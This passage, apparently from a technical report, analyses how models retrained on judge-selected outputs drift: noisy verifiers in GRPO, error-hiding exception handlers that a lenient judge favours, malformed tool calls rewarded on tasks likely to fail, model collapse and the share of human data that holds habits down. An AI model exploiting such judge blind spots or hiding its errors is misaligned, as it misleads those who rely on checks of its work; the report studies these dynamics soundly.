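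Everything in the equation except J is positive, so wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is 0, there is only random drift. As long as J is positive, a noisy judge slows learning but doesn't change where it ends, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate." A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of training steps needed.

The delay can be worse late in training. With a perfect judge, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time. If the judge rejects some good answers, the share falls only in proportion to 1/t. If developers penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, as many do, the share settles above zero at a level that depends on J, so noise affects the final share of wrong answers as well as the speed of training.

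To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 10,239 Python problems. They treated the test suite's verdicts as correct and flipped some at random. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of 594 held-out problems on the first attempt.

| J | TPR | FPR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.16% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 16.0% |
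| 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 | 14.6% |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 18.6% |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 20.8% |

The direction changes where the theory predicts. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the claim about where training eventually ends up is still open, because training stopped after 1,410 steps, when the noisy runs were still behind.

The equation predicts the sizes of the accuracy changes less well. At the starting accuracy, it predicts a push about a fifteenth as strong when J is −0.1 as when J is 1, yet the model lost more accuracy at −0.1 than it gained at 1. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model may write longer answers, which hit the length limit and automatically score zero. That error would be linked to the form of the answer and would lower J further.

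The two runs with a J of 0.3 also differ, with the judge that accepts every good answer doing worse than the judge with no false positives. Rad and colleagues connect this to the late-training speeds, but those favour the judge that did worse. The equation explains the result better when applied at the start of training. With 87% of answers wrong, it gives the judge with no false positives about 2.3 times the speed of the other judge. This is only a rough check, because the equation describes one request at a time and 87% is an average over many.

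Other experiments with random flips mostly agree with the theory. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on a maths benchmark when 40% of the training questions had flipped rewards, compared with 75.9% without flips. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% of rewards flipped, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

### What the theory of random errors leaves out

The derivation assumes that the judge treats all good answers alike and all bad answers alike. Correlated errors break this assumption. Here are 1,000 traces from the coding assistant, judged with the 40% false positive rate for handlers:

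| | Produced | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Good, with handler | 40 | 36 |
| Good, without handler | 450 | 405 |
| Bad, with handler | 60 | 24 |
| Bad, without handler | 450 | 45 |
| All | 1,000 | 510 |

The share of bad traces falls from 51% to 13.5%, as a positive J implies, but the share with the harmful handler rises from 10% to 11.8%. In later rounds, the outcome depends partly on how much the model improves, because the judge's leniency towards bad traces raises the handler's share only while there are bad traces.

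Gupta and Joshi call errors *systematic* if they depend on a property of the answer, such as a keyword that triggers acceptance, and note that no equivalent theory yet covers such errors when a model can learn to exploit them under GRPO. Many experiments also omit systematic errors. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, flip test results at random and state that this does not model a judge's persistent blind spots. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trains a small model on maths problems with degraded graders and concludes that a grader that measures the wrong thing redirects the model rather than slowing it down.

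Errors can also cluster without favouring any habit. Xin (2026), in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?*, examined 24,998 groups, each containing eight answers to one question. The judge's failures within a group had a correlation of 0.53, although the question's difficulty may explain part of this. But errors favour a habit only if they differ between answers that have it and answers that don't.

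### Failed traces that nobody counts

Developers sometimes remove traces before the judge sees them, such as those containing a malformed *tool call* (an instruction to run a program or search the web) that the software can't read. Even if they only mean to clean up the data, discarding these traces can act as a label error.

Discarding failures does not affect training if the model only imitates accepted traces, since discarded and rejected failures are both absent from the training set. It does inflate R if developers calculate R from the remaining traces, and it affects methods that also learn from failures.

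Suppose a model answers a request eight times under GRPO: two answers succeed, four fail after a proper attempt, and two contain malformed calls. If all six failures score 0, each gets an adjusted score of −0.58, while the six proper attempts, including the two successes, average +0.19. Training therefore makes malformed calls rarer. If the developer discards the two malformed answers before the scores are adjusted, the proper attempts average 0 and the malformed ones contribute nothing, so training no longer makes malformed calls rarer.

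Fixed rewards can make the problem worse. Suppose a success scores +1, a failure −1 and a discarded trace 0. On a task where the model succeeds 20% of the time, a proper attempt scores −0.6 on average, so a malformed call, which gets the trace discarded, scores better. Training then favours broken tool calls on tasks the model would probably fail, as Jackson and colleagues saw at Cursor.

*Arctic-SWE* (2026), which trains agents to fix software bugs, scores malformed output at −1 and a genuine but failed attempt at 0. Equal scores would give the agent too little reason to avoid malformed output. An agent that runs out of turns also gets 0, because a penalty would discourage exploration.

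Malformed calls can spread even when developers keep the traces. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) describes a web research agent that initially received an error message after a malformed call and could continue. This worked reasonably well with an 8-billion-parameter model, but a 4-billion-parameter model frequently collapsed after about 40 training steps into producing many malformed calls. The developers then ended each attempt at its first malformed call and treated it as a format violation.

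Answers that hit a length or time limit are a harder case. DeepSWE, an earlier coding agent project, recommended excluding them from the training update. *SWE-Master* (2026) tried this, and rewards fell steadily until training collapsed. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that exclusion helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. This would make sense if a short limit cuts off many sound answers, while a long one mostly cuts off answers that would have failed anyway.

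*SynPlanResearch-R1* counts malformed answers in the group's average but does not train on them directly. In the example, training would still select against the two malformed answers, but more weakly. The gap between them and the proper attempts would be 0.19, compared with 0.77 if training used them fully.

Discarding a trace is right when the model didn't cause its failure. During the development of *iCoder-27B* (2026), missing files and mismatched tools sometimes stopped the test program before it could evaluate the model's code. Counting these cases as failures would have taught the model to avoid code that may have been fine. The AI agent running the development retried these cases and excluded any that still failed from both the group statistics and the training update.

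Timeouts are harder to classify because an overloaded server and a program stuck in a loop can leave the same record. If timeouts are more common in traces with a habit than in other traces for the same kind of task, discarding the timed-out traces may protect the habit.

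## Theory: where repeated rounds settle

A *fixed point* is a habit rate that another round of selection and training leaves unchanged. We can look for fixed points by applying the odds rule repeatedly, assuming for now that training copies the accepted rates exactly and that nobody adds outside data.

If R is the same in every round, t rounds multiply the habit's odds by R to the power t. The rate approaches 100% if R is above 1 and 0% if R is below 1, which are the only fixed points in those cases. A slight advantage leads to the same limit as a large one but takes more rounds. If R is 1, every rate is a fixed point and the habit's rate changes only by chance. With 500 accepted traces, chance typically shifts a 10% rate by about 1.3 percentage points per round.

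### When acceptance changes as the habit spreads

R probably won't stay constant for long. Users might put up with a habit they see occasionally and tire of it when they see it everywhere. Suppose the judge always accepts 50% of traces without the habit, but its acceptance rate for traces with the habit is 0.6 − 0.2p. That rate is 60% when the habit is very rare and 40% when every trace has it, so

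R(p) = (0.6 − 0.2p) / 0.5 = 1.2 − 0.4p

This equals 1 when p is 50%. Below 50% the habit grows, and above 50% it shrinks.

| Rounds | R = 0.8 | R = 1.2 | R = 1.2 − 0.4p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 12 | 0.8% | 50% | 31% |
| 24 | 0.05% | 90% | 44% |
| 36 | under 0.01% | 99% | 48% |

To check whether a fixed point is stable, push the rate slightly away from it and see whether the next round brings it back. One round multiplies a small distance from an intermediate fixed point p* by

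1 + p*(1 − p*) × R′(p*)

where R′ is the slope of R. Here that is 1 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.9, so a habit at 54% moves to about 53.6%, and each further round removes another tenth of the distance. The fixed point is stable if the multiplier is between −1 and 1. A multiplier below −1 would make the rate overshoot further each time, but at 50% that requires R to fall very steeply, for example from 1.5 to 0.5 as the habit goes from 45% to 55%.

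If acceptance with the habit instead rises with p, as 0.4 + 0.2p, R is still 1 at 50%, but the multiplier is 1.1, so 50% becomes a tipping point. Over repeated rounds, a habit that starts at 49% falls toward 0%, and one that starts at 51% rises toward 100%.

R can also change because the model gets better at its work. The earlier judge accepts 40% of bad traces with error-hiding handlers but only 10% of bad traces without them. R was 1.2 when 50% of traces without handlers and 40% of those with handlers were good. If both shares rise by 45 points, to 95% and 85%, handlers still lower the share of good traces by 10 points, but R falls to 0.96 because there are fewer bad traces for the judge to wrongly accept. With that 10-point gap fixed, R drops below 1 once about 83% of traces without handlers are good. A harmful habit can therefore grow in early rounds and fade later under the same judge,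 provided the model improves in other ways.

### When users pick one output out of several

Some products show several outputs and let the user choose. Midjourney, an image generator, offers four images per request, and the public dataset JourneyDB contains the ones that users chose to enlarge. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens if each new model trains only on such choices.

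In their model, the user sees K outputs and picks output x with probability

e^r(x) / (sum of e^r over all K outputs)

where r is the reward, a number for how much users like an output. Exact training on the picks multiplies the probability of each output by some factor. If K is very large, the factor is e^r(x) divided by the average of e^r. For two outputs whose rewards differ by d, R is then e^d.

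Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

(K − 1)/K × Var(e^r) / e^r*

where r* is the highest reward among outputs the starting model can produce. This resembles the covariance formula, with reward itself as the habit. Progress continues as long as rewards vary, so it ends only when all remaining outputs are equally liked. The model converges to the highest-reward outputs that were present at the start, in their original proportions to each other.

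They also connect the loop to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which maximises the average reward minus β times the model's distance from its starting point. With very large K, t rounds of picking and retraining produce exactly the same model as this method with β = 1/t. Ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1, and a hundred to β = 0.01. So even if each round takes an equally mild step, the effective penalty for moving away from the starting point shrinks towards zero as the rounds continue.

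A small K limits how much a habit can grow in one round, because the factor by which its share is multiplied is always below K. With four outputs per request (K = 4), a habit at 10% can't exceed 40% after one round. The same limit applies with a judge that accepts a quarter of all traces.

If a habit has a reward advantage of only 0.05, users comparing two otherwise equal answers prefer the one with the habit 51.2% of the time, which few audits would detect. With K very large, R is 1.051, and the habit goes from 10% to 50% in 44 rounds. This takes about 59 rounds with K = 4 and about 88 with K = 2. That is irrelevant for a team that retrains once a year, but at Cursor's fastest pace, 88 rounds take 18 days.

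But a habit that grows at first may still lose in the end. Suppose the starting model produces three kinds of answer:

- 89% are plain, with a reward of 0.
- 10% contain the handler, with a reward of 0.1.
- 1% are excellent and have no handler, with a reward of 0.2.

With K very large, the handler's share climbs to about 35% after 22 rounds, because it gains on the plain answers. By then the excellent answers are no longer rare, and they overtake the handler, whose share drops to 15% after 40 rounds and 2% after 60. R measured in the first round gives the direction of the next step, but the final result depends on which answers have the highest reward. The theory also assumes exact training on unlimited samples. In practice, if excellent answers made up one in 100,000, a round with 1,000 traces would usually contain none for the model to imitate.

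Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. In each round, their model generated 50,000 images and trained on 2,500 picked using rewards from an image classifier. When the reward was the classifier's probability that the image showed a plane, the model collapsed to planes within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in the most likely class for each image. This reward favours no class by design, but the classifier's confidence is higher for some classes than others, so the classes' shares of the generated images grew more and more unequal. Because the experiment used a simulated user, it is better evidence about the mathematics than about real users.

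### Convergence to the judge's own view

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a judge that can only accept or reject data points. The model is a linear regression, which predicts a number from inputs using a set of coefficients. The first estimate of the coefficients comes from real data. In each later round, the current model generates new data points, the judge discards those too far from what it considers plausible, and the model refits its coefficients to the rest.

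The judge has its own estimate of the coefficients, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center", and it accepts points within a band around the predictions from that estimate. They prove that the model converges to the judge's estimate if the generated data are suitably designed and the number of accepted samples keeps growing. With a stricter judge, the model converges faster but to the same point.

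Reply length gives a rough analogue. Suppose the best average length is 180 words, the judge's ideal is 200, and the model starts at 140. If each round removes 30% of the distance to the judge's ideal, the average goes from 140 to 158, 171, 179, 186, 190 and on towards 200. After three rounds, the average is about one word short of the best length. Further rounds make it worse, until replies average about 20 words too long. A team that stopped measuring after round three would conclude that the loop works.

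In the theorem, early gains come from reduced noise. A first estimate from little real data can be far off in any direction, and a roughly correct judge moves it back toward the truth. With an unbiased judge, the model keeps improving until it reaches the truth. With a slightly biased judge, the improvement stalls or reverses, and with a strongly biased one, the model ends up worse than it started. Without a judge, repeated rounds don't push the model in any particular direction.

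This model settles at a centre, while the model of Ferbach and colleagues goes to the extremes of reward. One reason for the difference is what the learner can represent. If it could imitate any distribution exactly, a fixed accept-or-reject rule would change its outputs only in the first round, because the judge would accept every output after that. The regression model can only move its average and adds the same amount of noise each time, so some outputs keep falling outside the band. If the average is off-centre, more fall outside on one side, and discarding them moves the average back towards the centre.

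Yi and colleagues also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits and then retrained it for 40 rounds on its own outputs. The judge was a network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. They kept the 10% of images it rated highest within each digit, so that digits that are easy to generate wouldn't take over. The best result was 21.2 on a standard measure of distance from real images, where lower is better, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Quality improved quickly and then levelled off. With weaker judges it levelled off earlier or declined, and retraining without a judge severely damaged the images.

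In a third test, a small language model wrote news summaries and retrained on the 12.5% that shared the most words with human-written ones. It improved for several rounds and then stabilised. These results fit the theory, though a plateau alone doesn't show that a model has reached the judge's centre. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no single "true model" of language to measure against.

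### When imitating success reaches the optimum

As mentioned earlier, exact rounds of imitating successful traces approach the best policy that uses only actions the starting policy sometimes took. Brun and Sun, who proved this, also calculate how long it can take. For a single choice, the success rate is within ε of the best possible after at most

log( (1 − D) / (Dε) ) / log E

rounds, where D is the starting probability of the best option and E is its success rate divided by that of the second-best option. With the handler, D is 0.1 and E is 0.60/0.50 = 1.2, so 50 rounds are enough to come within a tenth of a percentage point of 60% acceptance. (The odds rule gives 38, since the bound is cautious.) If the judge accepted 50.5% of traces with handlers instead of 60%, the bound would be 915 rounds. Brun and Sun have a second bound, log(1/D)/ε, which doesn't depend on E and is smaller when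 the options are very close and ε isn't too small.

"Best" means best according to the judge. If a coding assistant's judge slightly favors handlers, the optimum is a model that always adds them, and by the theorem, the loop converges to that model.

For tasks with many steps, the value of an early choice depends on how well the model handles the later ones, so progress can be much slower. Brun and Sun's bound then grows as a power of 1/ε, and the exponent can be arbitrarily large. The bound also requires *discounting*, meaning that later rewards count for less. A single verdict at the end of a trace normally involves no discounting, so for loops that use one, the theorem shows where repeated rounds settle but not how long they take.

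Convergence also requires some chance of success from every state. If the starting model never recovers from a certain kind of error, no accepted trace shows how to recover, and further rounds don't help. Exact rounds never reduce an action's probability to zero if it sometimes succeeds, so a habit that has almost disappeared can come back if the judge changes.

### When users' preferences follow the model

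All these results assume that the judge's standards are fixed. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences*, Wei, Xie and colleagues (2026) let those standards change. Users again pick one of K outputs, but after each round their preferences shift towards the new model's average output. Wei and colleagues reason that people come to like what they see often, and cite evidence that biased AI writing assistants change their users' opinions.

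The training step still stops only when all surviving outputs have the same reward. But now the process can settle on any one output, with the model producing nothing else and users liking that output best. An output takes over completely if it starts out common enough and users' initial preferences are close enough to it. Wei and colleagues call this "winner lock-in", and as before, a larger K makes it faster.

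The simplest case has two kinds of output and users who adapt fully after each round. Their preference is then an average of the two kinds, weighted by how common each is, so they like the more common kind better. This makes 50% a tipping point, as in the example with acceptance of 0.4 + 0.2p. If users adapt slowly, an initial liking for a rare habit can push it past 50% before their preferences adjust, and from then on its familiarity makes them like it more.

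So the result depends on whether repeated exposure makes users like a habit more or tire of it. Fatigue can hold the habit at an intermediate rate, while liking pushes it to one end. Wei and colleagues assume liking, and their equations don't include users who tire of a phrase. In a real product both could happen, perhaps with users coming to like a style of answer but tiring of particular stock expressions.

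### Drift without a judge

Habits can also change without any selection, because a model may produce some outputs more often than they appear in its training data. Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, give the example of a program that tags photos of female healthcare workers. Two thirds of the training photos are tagged "nurse" and one third "doctor", and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A program that always chooses the most likely tag will label every new photo "nurse". If those photos become training data, the share tagged "nurse" rises. A program that samples tags at the learned rates will label two thirds of new photos "nurse", which preserves the share.

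The first program is right two thirds of the time, compared with five ninths for the program that samples. Being accurate on individual cases is therefore a different goal from preserving overall rates. Taori and Hashimoto call a training method *consistently calibrated* if the rate of some feature in the model's outputs stays close to its rate in the training data, whatever that data is.

A language model at temperature 0 behaves like the first program, and one at temperature 1 like the second. But the overall rate of a habit isn't enough to predict the effect of a low temperature. Handlers with a 10% probability on every request disappear at temperature 0. If they instead have a 60% probability on a sixth of requests and never appear on the others, the overall rate is also 10%, but temperature 0 raises it to 16.7%.

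Research on how languages change gives a more general account of such drift. In *iterated learning*, each person learns a language from examples produced by an earlier learner, then produces examples for the next. Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, analysed chains of learners who combine the examples with a *prior*, which is how probable they considered each language before seeing any examples. If each learner picks a language at random, in proportion to its probability after seeing the examples, the starting language has less and less influence as the chain grows. The probability of finding any given language then approaches its prior probability.

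Suppose the learner's prior for a habit has the same weight as 100 imaginary traces, 30 of which show the habit. The learner trains on 900 real traces, 90 of which show the habit, so its estimated rate is (90 + 30)/1,000 = 12%. The next learner's 900 traces include about 108 with the habit, which raises the estimate to 13.8%. After ten rounds the average estimate is 23%, and it eventually approaches 30%, even though no judge is involved. More data per round slows the drift but doesn't change the long-run average. With 9,900 real traces, each round closes only 1% of the remaining gap to 30%.

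Learners who always pick the most likely language behave differently. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (Kirby, 2017) describes a model in which such learners slightly prefer regular languages, and the languages end up far more regular than that preference would suggest. The strength of the preference makes no difference, but the effect is larger when each learner sees fewer examples. This would make sense if the preference acts as a tie-breaker. When the examples fit two languages about equally well, even a tiny preference decides between them, and such ties are more common when there are few examples.

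*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies this theory to language models by treating a model's built-in tendencies as its prior, but calls this a structural correspondence, not a mathematical equivalence. It cites work showing similar dynamics in learners that don't follow Bayes' rule. The proof also assumes that every learner has the same prior, as *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024) points out. That assumption fits loops in which each round starts from the original model, where the habit should drift towards whatever rate that model tends to produce. If training continues from the latest weights, the prior changes every round, and there may be no fixed rate for the habit to settle at.

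### Selection times reproduction

We can now put the two forces together. Let c be the habit's odds in the new model's traces divided by its odds in the training set, with the same mix of requests. If c is 1, training and generation reproduce the habit faithfully. Then

new odds = R × c × old odds

The habit grows if R × c is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. Fixed points between 0% and 100% are the rates at which R × c equals 1.

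Biologists have a similar condition for genes. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) defines a genotype's replacement rate as its fitness multiplied by the share of its offspring that inherit it without mutation. The fittest genotype can still lose if it mutates so often that a less fit but more reliably copied rival has a higher replacement rate.

The same can happen to a habit that a judge favours. Suppose R is 1.5, but the habit fails to carry over from the training examples to the new model's traces in a fifth of cases, and it never appears spontaneously. While the habit is rare, R × c is about 1.5 × 0.8 = 1.2, so it spreads. As it becomes more common, c falls, and the habit settles at 40%. If it failed to carry over in a third of cases, R × c would be at most 1 and the habit would die out.

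Temperature also changes c. In the earlier example with a 10% habit, R at 1.2 and temperature 0.7, c is about 0.42. R × c is then 0.51, so the odds roughly halve in one round. Low temperature favours whatever is already common, so c rises with the habit's rate, and R × c reaches 1 at a tipping point of about 35%. A handler that starts below that rate disappears over repeated rounds even though the judge prefers it, while one that starts above it spreads until it dominates. Holding the handler at 10% would require an R of 1.93.

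A product below 1 doesn't guarantee that a habit disappears. Bull and colleagues show that a genotype never vanishes completely if mutation can recreate it. Models can likewise produce a habit that their training example lacked. With R = 1.2 and a loss of one fifth, the product for a rare habit is 0.96, and the habit dies out if it never reappears. If it reappears in 1% of the cases where the example lacked it, it settles at about 13%. With a neutral judge, the same losses and reappearances would hold it at 4.8%, so the judge's mild preference nearly triples the rate.

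## Theory: how much fresh human data holds a habit down

So far, every training trace has come from the model itself. Developers can also add newly collected human work to each round. Let f, the *fresh human data share*, be its share of the training weight, and let h now stand for the habit's rate in that work. If training reproduces the rate in its mixture, the next generation's rate is

p_next = (1 − f) × pR / (1 + p(R − 1)) + f × h

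The fraction is the habit's rate among accepted traces, as given by the odds rule, so the full expression is a weighted average of the habit's rates in accepted traces and in human data.

Take first a habit that people never show, so that h is 0. While the habit is rare, selection multiplies its rate by about R each round and dilution multiplies it by 1 − f. The habit survives only if the product is above 1, which means

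f < 1 − 1/R

and it then settles at

p* = ((1 − f)R − 1) / (R − 1)

| R | Human share that eliminates the habit | Fall in the settled rate per point of human data |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 4.8% | 21 points |
| 1.2 | 16.7% | 6 points |
| 1.5 | 33.3% | 3 points |
| 2 | 50% | 2 points |

Without human data, all four habits would end up in every trace. A mild preference needs less human data to cancel it, so the fall from 100% to zero happens over a narrower range. With R at 1.2, a human share of 5% leaves the habit at 70%, 10% leaves it at 40%, and 15% leaves it at 10%. (If training and generation don't copy the habit faithfully, R × c takes the place of R in the threshold.)

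### When people have the habit too

Human work usually contains some of the habit. Suppose h is 2%, R is 1.2 and the habit starts at 10%:

| Human share | After one round | In the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 11.8% | 100% |
| 5% | 11.3% | 71% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 43% |
| 15% | 10.3% | 18% |
| 20% | 9.8% | 7.4% |
| 30% | 8.8% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 6.9% | 2.5% |

After one round of training, the habit's rate differs by only two percentage points between a 10% and a 30% share of fresh human data. In the long run, the rate is 43% with the 10% share and 3.6% with the 30% share.

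The difference comes from compounding over rounds. In each round the model picks up a little of the habit from human data, and each later round multiplies that amount by about (1 − f)R. With 30% human data the multiplier is 0.84, and the total levels off at about six times the amount picked up in one round. With 20% it is 0.96, and the total would reach 25 times that amount if the habit stayed rare. With 10% it is 1.08, so the habit keeps growing until it is so common that selection can add little more.

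If R is above 1 and the mixture still contains some accepted traces, the habit settles above h. This is a problem when the habit is writing error-hiding handlers, because Parris's scanner found about 70% as many exception-handling failures in human files as in AI files. Using that ratio as a rough guide, a habit that starts at 10% has an h of 7%. With a human share of 30%, the habit still rises to nearly 12%.

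To keep a habit at its present rate p, developers need a share of

f = (p' − p) / (p' − h)

where p' is the rate among accepted traces. For the handler, this is 15% if people never write such code, 18% if h is 2%, and 37% if h is 7%. Removing bad handlers from the human code first might therefore be cheaper than collecting more of it.

Determining which side of the threshold a loop is on also takes a lot of data. In the earlier example, the judge accepted 60 of 100 traces with handlers and 450 of 900 without them. Those samples give a 95% interval for R of about 1.01 to 1.43, so the threshold could be anywhere from 1% to 30%.

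### Migration against selection

Population geneticists have used the same formula for a long time. Bürger (2013), in *A Survey on Migration-Selection Models in Population Genetics*, describes an island where a fraction m of each new generation has immigrant parents from a continent. The frequency of a gene variant on the island follows

p_next = (1 − m) × p × w/w̄ + m × q

where w is the variant's fitness, w̄ is the island's average fitness and q is the variant's frequency on the continent. Human data play the part of the immigrants, and acceptance plays the part of fitness. If the continent lacks the variant, it can invade the island from a low frequency when m is below 1 − w₂₂/w₁₂. Here w₁₂ is the fitness of individuals with one copy and w₂₂ that of individuals with none. Carriers of a rare variant nearly always have one copy, so w₁₂/w₂₂ corresponds to R. Bürger traces these models to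 work by Haldane and Wright around 1930.

Habits that always occur together could be harder to hold down with human data. *Reproductive isolation via polygenic local adaptation in sub-divided populations* describes a similar effect in biology. When selection acts on few genes, the local variants decline fairly smoothly as migration increases, whereas with many genes they persist much better at first and then collapse past a critical migration rate. This happens because selection removes immigrant genes in groups before interbreeding can separate them. Ten habits with an R of 1.05 each would have a joint R of about 1.63 if their effects multiply, and the threshold for human data would be 39% instead of 4.8%. A model can probably learn some of them separately, so this is an extreme case.

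Human data also hold back good behaviour that people seldom show. Wei and colleagues derive the long-run mixture for many kinds of output when users pick from a very large number of options and their preferences stay fixed. Each output's share is its share in the human data multiplied by

f / (1 − (1 − f) × s)

where s is e^r for that output divided by the final average of e^r. Recall the model with 89% plain answers, 10% with handlers and 1% excellent ones. Without human data, the excellent answers eventually took over. If 20% of each round's data is human work with the original mixture, handlers settle at about 15% and excellent answers at only 4%.

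### Bounds that leave out the judge

Much of the published theory covers training on unselected outputs. Taori and Hashimoto consider a pool that grows each round by m human-made samples and k model-made ones. Suppose the rate of some feature in a model's outputs never differs from the rate in its training data by more than an error δ. They prove that the model's rate then stays within

(m + k)/m × δ

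of the human rate. The factor (m + k)/m is 1/f, so at a 20% human share the limit is five times the error. An error of one point can therefore grow to five points, but no further. In the long run, human data close a fraction f of the gap in each round while the error can reopen it by δ, so the gap can't exceed δ/f.

We can extend this reasoning to a judge by treating the effect of selection as the error. With R at 1.2, one round of selection raises a habit's rate by at most 4.6 points, and only in the model-made part of the mixture. At a human share of 10%, this limits the habit to 41 points above the human rate, almost exactly the gap in the table above. At 30%, the limit is 10.6 points, but the true gap is 1.6. The bound has no threshold because it assumes the same maximum error at every rate, whereas selection can add very little to a rare habit.

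*On the Stability of Iterative Retraining of Generative Models* (Bertrand, Bose and colleagues, 2023) proves that a model that starts close to the best fit to real data will return to it if model-made samples are less than a third of the training mixture. The limit is somewhat lower when even the best achievable model fits the data imperfectly. Ferbach and colleagues later removed the one-third limit for models that can fit the data well enough. For example, if the penalty for imperfect fit in these theorems is 0.1, the first theorem allows up to 31% model-made data and the second up to 83%.

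Neither figure is a safe share for a loop with a judge. When R is 1, the formula at the start of this section has no threshold, and even 5% human data halves the gap to the human rate in 14 rounds. The limits in these theorems come from imperfect models, so they don't depend on how strongly a judge favours a habit. The matching experiments measured image quality. One image generator stayed stable on CIFAR-10 with equal amounts of real and generated images, but on a dataset of faces it needed more than twice as many real images as generated ones.

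Marchi, Silvestre and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Model Collapse*, argue that earlier work understated how much human data is needed when a model has very many possible outputs. Their condition for how much is enough depends on the rarest outcome in the human data, and it is extremely conservative for a single habit. If people show the habit 2% of the time, temperature is 1 and training is exact, it requires over 5,000 human samples for every model-generated one. Yet in the equation they start from, any positive amount of human data would bring the habit back to 2%. Meeting the condition is therefore sufficient, but much less human data may also be enough.

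### Bounds that include the judge

Ferbach and colleagues also mix real data into a loop where users pick one of K outputs. They prove that the model stays within a fixed distance of the real data if the real share is above 1 − 1/K, which is 50% for two outputs and 75% for four. This is the same threshold formula with K in place of R, since one round can multiply a habit's share by at most K. With four outputs and 90% real data, no habit can exceed 1.5 times its rate in the real data.

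But the loop still moves towards what users prefer. If it starts from the real data and rewards vary, the average of e^r is higher in every later round than in the real data. The CIFAR-10 experiment again used a classifier's confidence to judge images, but now put two thirds of the training weight on real images. The classes stayed roughly equal in size, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

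This movement can be harmful when the judge is wrong. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) let some users choose by a different reward, such as one set by a competitor. If that reward conflicts with what genuine users want, the proof no longer guarantees that the model will please them at least as well as the real data do. They conclude that adding real data is not a sufficient defence. This is consistent with the formula, in which a harmful habit with R above 1 settles at a rate above h for any human share below 100%.

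Wei and colleagues find a stronger benefit when users come to like what they see often. Enough reference data prevents winner lock-in, because the loop then has a single equilibrium that every starting point leads to. The proof requires at least 83% reference data even when users barely distinguish between outputs. At the preference strength in the experiments, fewer than one sample in ten billion could be model-made for the proof to hold. In practice, 90% reference data was enough to keep the ten image classes close to equal in two runs with opposite initial preferences. Without reference data, an initial preference for planes raised their share of images from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds.

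### Keeping old data

*A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) distinguishes two remedies for degradation: adding new real data in every round and keeping all earlier data. The second is cheaper because it doesn't require collecting new real data.

In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) trained small language models of 9 to 125 million parameters on children's stories. In each round, they trained a new model from scratch and used it to generate an equally large set of stories for the next round. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models became steadily worse at predicting held-out text. When the new stories were added to the originals, later models did as well as the first or better. The larger dataset explains only part of this difference, because models trained on purely model-made sets of the same growing size still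 got worse, though more slowly. For linear regression, they prove that the error stays below a fixed limit if data accumulates. Earlier work had shown that the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds if each new set replaces the last.

These experiments had no judge. Suppose there is one, R is 1.2, the original data show a habit in 10% of examples, and every round adds a batch of accepted traces as large as the original data. After ten rounds the habit is at 14%, compared with 41% if each batch replaced the last. After 100 rounds it is at about 20%, compared with practically 100%. The habit keeps growing, but more slowly as the pool gets larger. If the product grows so fast that every round doubles the pool, the habit passes 50% after about two dozen rounds.

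Later work is also mostly about general degradation. *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions of "model collapse", all involving declining performance, and argues that the best-known scenarios are avoidable because developers don't normally delete their old data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026) includes the proposition that accumulating data prevents collapse, by which it means shrinking variety and the loss of rare cases. A model can avoid these problems while one habit spreads. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) is more relevant to habits. It notes that biases from selection and generation settings tend to grow over successive rounds, and that mixing is safe only below a limit that depends on the task.

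An average measure can miss the loss of particular features. In Gerstgrasser and colleagues' experiment with generated faces, accumulation greatly slowed the rise in error and preserved major differences such as gender, but the later models no longer seemed to produce glasses or accessories.

### What the human share has to mean

The human share in the formula is a share of training weight, which can be very different from the share of documents. For handlers, the relevant weight is on places in the code where a handler could go. Suppose 30% of the documents are human, but a human document has one such place and an agent's trace has nine. If every place counts equally, the human share is only 4.5%, well below the 16.7% threshold for an R of 1.2. Developers would have to give the human examples nine times their normal weight to reach 30%. Weighting also matters when data accumulate. *Recursive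 Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulation fills the pool with model-made data and produces a worse final model than real data alone, and proposes weighting the data.

The human data also have to cover the requests where the habit occurs. Taori and Hashimoto's theorem assumes this coverage, because it has people and models respond to the same kinds of input. In the coding example, 20% of requests involved databases or networks, and handlers were most common there. If the human code contains no such requests, then for a model that tells them apart from other requests, f is zero on them, whatever the overall human share. If the human data consist only of such requests, 8% of the total weight is enough to make up 30% of the weight on those requests.

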